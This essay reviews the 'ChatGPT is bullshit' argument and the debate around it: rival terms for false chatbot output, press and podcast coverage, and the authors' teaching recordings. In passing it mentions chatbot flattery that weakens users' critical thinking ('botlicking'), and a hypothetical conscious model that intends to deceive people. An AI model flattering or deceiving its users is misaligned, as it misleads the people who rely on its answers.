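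He would teach students how the technology works and how to question its answers. In a longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that the rhetoric of bullshit undermines this kind of harm reduction. The survey figures don't show that the word did any damage, but they also give little evidence that it put many students off.

Routledge proposes words for particular faults instead of one term for everything. "Botsplaining" is a confident explanation with no basis, and "botlicking" is flattery that threatens the user's critical thinking. These words are more informative than "bullshit", but a person can apply them only after noticing the fault, a limitation he doesn't discuss. The lawyer didn't know that his citations were baseless, so the word "botsplaining" would not have helped him, but a general distrust of chatbots would have.

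That is the best defence of the blanket term, but it was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A warning about every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to check, and people who find that most answers are right will probably start to ignore it.

### Rival terms

Other critics of "hallucination" have suggested different replacements, such as Edwards's "confabulation". *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an AuntMinnie article, describes a letter to a medical journal by the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton, who considers that word more consistent with clinical usage. Slater and his co-authors reply in their paper that "confabulation" also comes from human psychology and suggests that something exceptional happens when an answer is false. Pantsar and Fabry add that people who confabulate from memory seem to remember events from their own lives, and that a chatbot has no such events to remember.

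Some people also find "hallucination" stigmatizing, because it is a symptom of illnesses such as schizophrenia. Anna Mills and Nate Angell raised this objection on the podcast The Tech Humanist Show, where they argued for "mirage" instead. An advantage of "mirage" is that it attributes the mistake to the person looking, since a mirage has no experiences of its own. Stigma is not among the article's three reasons, although it favours "bullshit" over both psychiatric terms because "bullshit" is not the name of a symptom.

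The plainest option is to avoid metaphors altogether. Pantsar and Fabry suggest "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or simply "wrong". Marwala (2025), in *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, likewise wants technical terms that direct attention to the data and the model's design. These words attribute nothing human to the program, so they fit the authors' second reason better than "bullshit" does. But they apply only to false answers, so they can't express the authors' claim that a chatbot produces its true answers in the same way.

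But that claim doesn't need the word "bullshit" either. Furze reports that Bender and her collaborators call a chatbot's errors "undesirable output" and describe everything it produces, true or false, as "probabilistically produced synthetic text". This wording makes the authors' main point without suggesting a speaker who doesn't care about the truth. It is also much harder to remember than "bullshit", which limits what it can do for public understanding.

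On that measure "bullshit" has done well. In 2024 Pantsar and Fabry named three popular metaphors for chatbot mistakes, and in the abstract of their later version in *Synthese* they name two, "hallucinating" and "bullshitting". But "hallucination" is still in use. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025), a framework for research on false AI output, keeps the word but attributes the errors to limited data, the way models generate text and badly chosen training goals. None of these causes requires a chatbot to perceive anything.

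## Interviews, teaching recordings and press coverage

Journalists presented the argument to general readers before its authors did. *Scholars* (Dolan, 2024), a piece for the psychology news site PsyPost, summarised the academic paper on 9 June 2024, the day after it appeared online and more than five weeks before the Scientific American article. Dolan quotes only the paper, mostly its conclusion. He keeps the claim that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, but leaves out the distinction between soft and hard bullshit. He also attributes to the philosophers the view that AI models "do not have beliefs, intentions, or understanding". This is more definite than it needed to be, because they meant their argument to work whether or not ChatGPT has intentions.

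Dolan ends with OpenAI's position, taken from a 2023 blog post. The company wrote that it had used answers flagged by users as incorrect to improve its models, and that GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual content than GPT-3.5". The figure alone doesn't show how accurate either model is, since a rise from 50% to 70% and a rise from 70% to 98% are both increases of 40%. But training a model on its reported errors is an attempt to make it accurate, which conflicts with the philosophers' premise that ChatGPT's makers designed it to be convincing and not to be accurate. Their argument needs that premise, but Dolan doesn't mention the conflict.

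The AI news site The Decoder also summarised the paper without an interview, but it kept the distinction between soft and hard bullshit and put it in the headline, *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading "soft bullshit"*. The article mentions ChatGPT's warning that it may make mistakes, and suggests that this may not be enough to clear ChatGPT of hard bullshit. That seems right, because honest reference books contain mistakes too, so readers can't infer from a warning about mistakes that the writer was indifferent to the truth. The article closes by quoting ChatGPT's agreement with the study, which is no evidence for the study if the philosophers are right.

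On the linguistics blog Language Log, Mark Liberman posted the abstract by Hicks and colleagues next to a long passage from Frankfurt, and later added that ChatGPT and similar programs were best seen as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". He didn't elaborate, but the phrase suggests that the real bullshitter is a person behind the program. One reader asked whether this was supposed to be a new insight, and another said that people had been pointing it out for well over a year. A third argued that LLMs have no motives, and that companies which misrepresent their products are liars, not bullshitters. A reader called Seth thought that the audience deceive themselves by believing that the program is trying to inform them. This would explain why people can trust a program even when they know it is one, without assuming that the program intends anything. On this account, though, nobody is trying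 to deceive, so it doesn't support the charge of hard bullshit.

### What the authors told reporters

Two outlets spoke to the authors. Sullivan's *Why experts are using the word ‘bullshit’ to describe AI’s flaws*, in the business magazine Fast Company, quotes an email from Hicks, who hoped the word would help "consumers and regulators" understand why LLMs often get things wrong. Unlike the Scientific American article, it also mentions that connecting a model to a database of reliable information has reduced false answers in many contexts but not eliminated them.

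His example of the remaining errors is Wired's investigation of the AI search tool Perplexity, headlined "Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine". Sullivan says the headline referred to the Glasgow paper. If so, the label had already moved from a chatbot that answers from memory to a product designed to look things up, for which the philosophers' argument is weaker.

Sullivan is less reliable on why "hallucination" is the wrong word. He says the philosophers argued that only something with some awareness of or regard for the truth can hallucinate. Their objection was about perception. Macbeth needs eyes to see a dagger that isn't there, but he doesn't need a regard for truth. Sullivan also describes LLMs as "more concerned with sounding truthy" than with being correct, which attributes a concern to the program. The philosophers wanted to discourage this way of talking, although their own verb,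 "bullshit", invites it.

Times Higher Education interviewed Hicks and Humphries for an article of 2 July 2024, in which the argument became more political. Humphries linked students' faith in ChatGPT to a wider belief that "tech bros will solve our problems", and cited Elon Musk's hyperloop, a proposed underground transit system for California, as an example of misplaced faith. He complained that people are too often told to give power to "someone who has done a bit of computer programming". The paper's claim that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth neither implies these views nor follows from them.

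Hicks thought that those of his students who come to class unprepared may find it easier to outsource their thinking to an expensive and much-hyped machine, when they "probably understand things better than they think". He had also recently seen many more C and D marks among first- and second-year students, and thought AI was the likely cause. This is weak evidence, because lecturers mainly notice AI use when it is obvious. In the University of Reading study that Routledge cites, coursework that researchers generated with AI earned grades about half a classification above the average student's. Students who use ChatGPT badly may well get poor marks often, but the study suggests that AI essays could already pass for better than average work.

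Neither article quotes Slater, but he and his two co-authors appeared in July 2024 on Better Offline, a podcast by the technology critic Ed Zitron. The episode, *The Academics That Think ChatGPT Is BS*, lasts an hour and four minutes. It is described as a "free-wheeling conversation about ChatGPT's mediocrity" and about how it "is not built to represent the world". The second topic is the philosophers' own, but mediocrity is a different complaint, because a speechwriter's skill does not determine whether they care about the truth. The published description also contrasts "BS" with "lies" and never mentions hallucinations, the word that the philosophers most wanted to replace.

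Hicks appeared alone on Shaping Opinion's *ChatGPT is Bullshit, with Michael Hicks* (2024), a 54-minute episode dated 22 July. Its description calls the paper "groundbreaking" and introduces Hicks as interested in how people use scientific laws and models to work out what is possible. Both podcasts' descriptions link to the academic paper. Shaping Opinion's doesn't link to the Scientific American article, which came out five days before the episode.

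### Slater's advice to students

The clearest record of what each author says individually is a set of short recordings that the University of Arkansas hosts with its online teaching materials. Slater made at least two, neither much longer than a hundred words. In both he talks about what students should do, without using the word "bullshit".

In *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, Slater argues that people who write essays, or communicate in any other way, have a duty to be aware of whether what they say is true. He says an LLM "is not a source for truth" because it does not verify anything against the real world, so students who rely on one heavily are failing in their "verification duties". This is a natural argument for a moral philosopher who writes about what people owe one another. Its advantage over the magazine article's argument is that it needs no theory of what goes on in ChatGPT,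 since the duty belongs to the student.

The weak step is from "does not verify" to "is not a source for truth". Routledge points out that a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, he argues, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. One of his readers replied that a compass becomes more erratic near the pole, and thought this made it a very good analogy for AI. This does improve the analogy, although navigators know roughly where a compass stops working, while a student usually can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are unreliable.

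Whether a student has failed in a duty depends on how reliable the source is and on what the student does next. Nobody expects students to check every sentence of a textbook, because its author, publisher and reviewers have done some of the checking. Nobody has done this for an answer that an LLM gives from memory. But if a chatbot finds a journal article that supports a claim and the student reads it, the student has verified the claim. Slater's advice is right for the student who copies an answer without checking it, and it will remain useful as chatbots improve. Even if 95 answers in 100 are correct, a student who can't identify the other five still has to check the claims that the essay depends on.

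In his other recording, *Unintended Plagiarism via LLMs*, Slater warns about plagiarism, a problem that has little to do with truth. He says that because ChatGPT's training data consist of billions of internet pages, many of the ideas in its output "might just be stolen from other people". His warning is meant even for students who are trying to "pull a fast one", since they could get into unexpected trouble.

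"Stolen" is a strong word, since many ideas on the internet are common property and a model can combine old ideas into something that no single page contains. Slater doesn't estimate how often a student would be caught out. But a student can't credit an idea without knowing where it came from, and an answer that a chatbot gives from memory doesn't show its sources. The warning also goes beyond the charge of bullshit, because a borrowed idea may be true, and a student who checked every fact in a chatbot's essay could still be guilty of plagiarism.

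### Two accounts of hard bullshit

In the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains to students the distinction that the magazine article leaves out. His example of hard bullshit is a politician who praises "this great country" without caring whether it is great, because he wants to seem principled when he only wants power. Humphries considers soft bullshit less malevolent but still a concern. He also mentions advertisers, together with politicians, as Frankfurt's examples of people who mislead us about their aims, which places them with the hard kind. In the paper, however, the three philosophers use the Marlboro advertisements to argue that some bullshit is soft.

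Humphries then says that LLMs are at least soft bullshitters, and that "if they're conscious, they're hard bullshitters". He asks students to suppose that LLMs are approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, though he doesn't believe they are. In that case, he argues, they would intend to produce text that looks as if a human wrote it, and so would intend to deceive us.

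This reasoning is hasty, because a program could be very capable without being conscious, and even if it were conscious, it might be honest. If it told its users that it was a program, it would not be deceiving them about who wrote the text. Humphries also says that LLMs "definitionally" cannot care about the truth, but he can't rely on this when he imagines one with intentions, since it might intend to tell the truth.

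In *For Media Students and Professionals*, Hicks says that ChatGPT has no mind or goals in the sense that people do, but that its makers programmed it to converse in a way "indistinguishable from a human agent". He thinks this may be enough to make it a hard bullshitter, though he calls the argument guarded. Because his argument doesn't depend on consciousness, it could apply to ChatGPT as it is, whereas the case that Humphries describes requires a conscious machine. Both are compatible with the paper, which gives more than one way to qualify as a hard bullshitter, but students who hear only the recordings will get two different explanations.

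Hicks's version also has to describe the task correctly. If the whole task were to pass for a human, ChatGPT would fail whenever it told a user that it was an AI, which it readily does. Its makers do partly want it to sound natural, but people can want that without wanting anyone to mistake the program for a person.

Hicks spends the rest of his recording advising journalists and publicists. He accepts that they need metaphors to explain technical subjects, but asks them to be careful with any metaphor supplied by someone who works in science or technology, because it may be "one that's good for marketing their product". This is sensible advice whatever one thinks of the paper, though "hallucination" is an imperfect example because researchers were using the word decades before ChatGPT existed. Journalists could apply the same caution to "bullshit", since a word that striking helps to market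 a paper.

Hicks also tells his audience that "the right metaphor to use isn't hallucination, it's bullshit". In the magazine article, the three philosophers call chatbots bullshit machines "in a technical sense", which sounds like a literal description. A metaphor is easier to defend, because it can be useful even if Fisher is right that a program without a mind isn't literally a speaker. But the philosophers would then have to show that the comparison helps people understand ChatGPT, not just that ChatGPT meets a definition.

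### The article's second text and third headline

The Scientific American article has changed since July 2024. Live Science's republication, *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating' — it's just churning out BS*, preserves an early version. Its headline abbreviates the swear word, but the article spells it out, as the original did. "Just churning out BS" also sounds like the everyday complaint that ChatGPT talks rubbish, and readers don't learn until the third paragraph that the authors mean something else.

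Most of the differences between the two texts are small matters of style, but a few affect the date or the sense:

| Live Science | Scientific American today |
|---|---|
| "Last year, for example, one lawyer" | "In 2023, for example, one lawyer" |
| "cannot care, and they are instead" | "cannot care, so they are" |
| "the LLM predicts" from its training data | "the LLM uses its training data to predict" |
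| "this may shift blame" | "we may shift blame" |

The change from "and" to "so" matters most. The early sentence makes two separate claims, that chatbots cannot care about truth and that they are bullshit machines. The current one presents the second as following from the first, which is the step critics dispute. The new wording about training data is slightly worse than the old because it could suggest that the program consults its training text as it answers. The model actually predicts from internal numbers that training has already adjusted. "We may shift blame" is an improvement because it makes clear that people do the shifting.

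The present headline, "AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes", gets this last point wrong. The philosophers argue that people may lose sight of who is responsible if they attribute agency to the program. The bullshitting itself does not have that effect, since on their view ChatGPT would go on bullshitting whatever anyone called it. The headline also presents AI as the agent that bullshits and makes mistakes, which encourages the habit the article warns against. The line below it, about the importance of accurate terminology, is a much better summary.

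Scientific American's author page for Slater lists the article under its new headline but with the original date, 17 July 2024. Blame is the last of the three reasons the authors give, but a reader who finds the article on that page could easily assume it was the main subject from the start.

### Readers

By 2 July 2024, according to Times Higher Education, people had read the academic paper more than 400,000 times. That is an average of over 16,000 times a day in less than four weeks, which is unusually high for a philosophy paper. Journals usually count visits to the page, so the total probably includes many people who came for the title and left after the abstract. It doesn't include people who know the argument only from the magazine, a podcast or a headline.

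In a November 2025 article, Routledge wrote that the bullshit framing had "swept academia" and argued that it rests on a misunderstanding. When a reader questioned his call for "memorable" concepts, he replied that the bullshit critique had obviously been memorable, and that it had also been useful because it started a valuable debate about what AI systems are.
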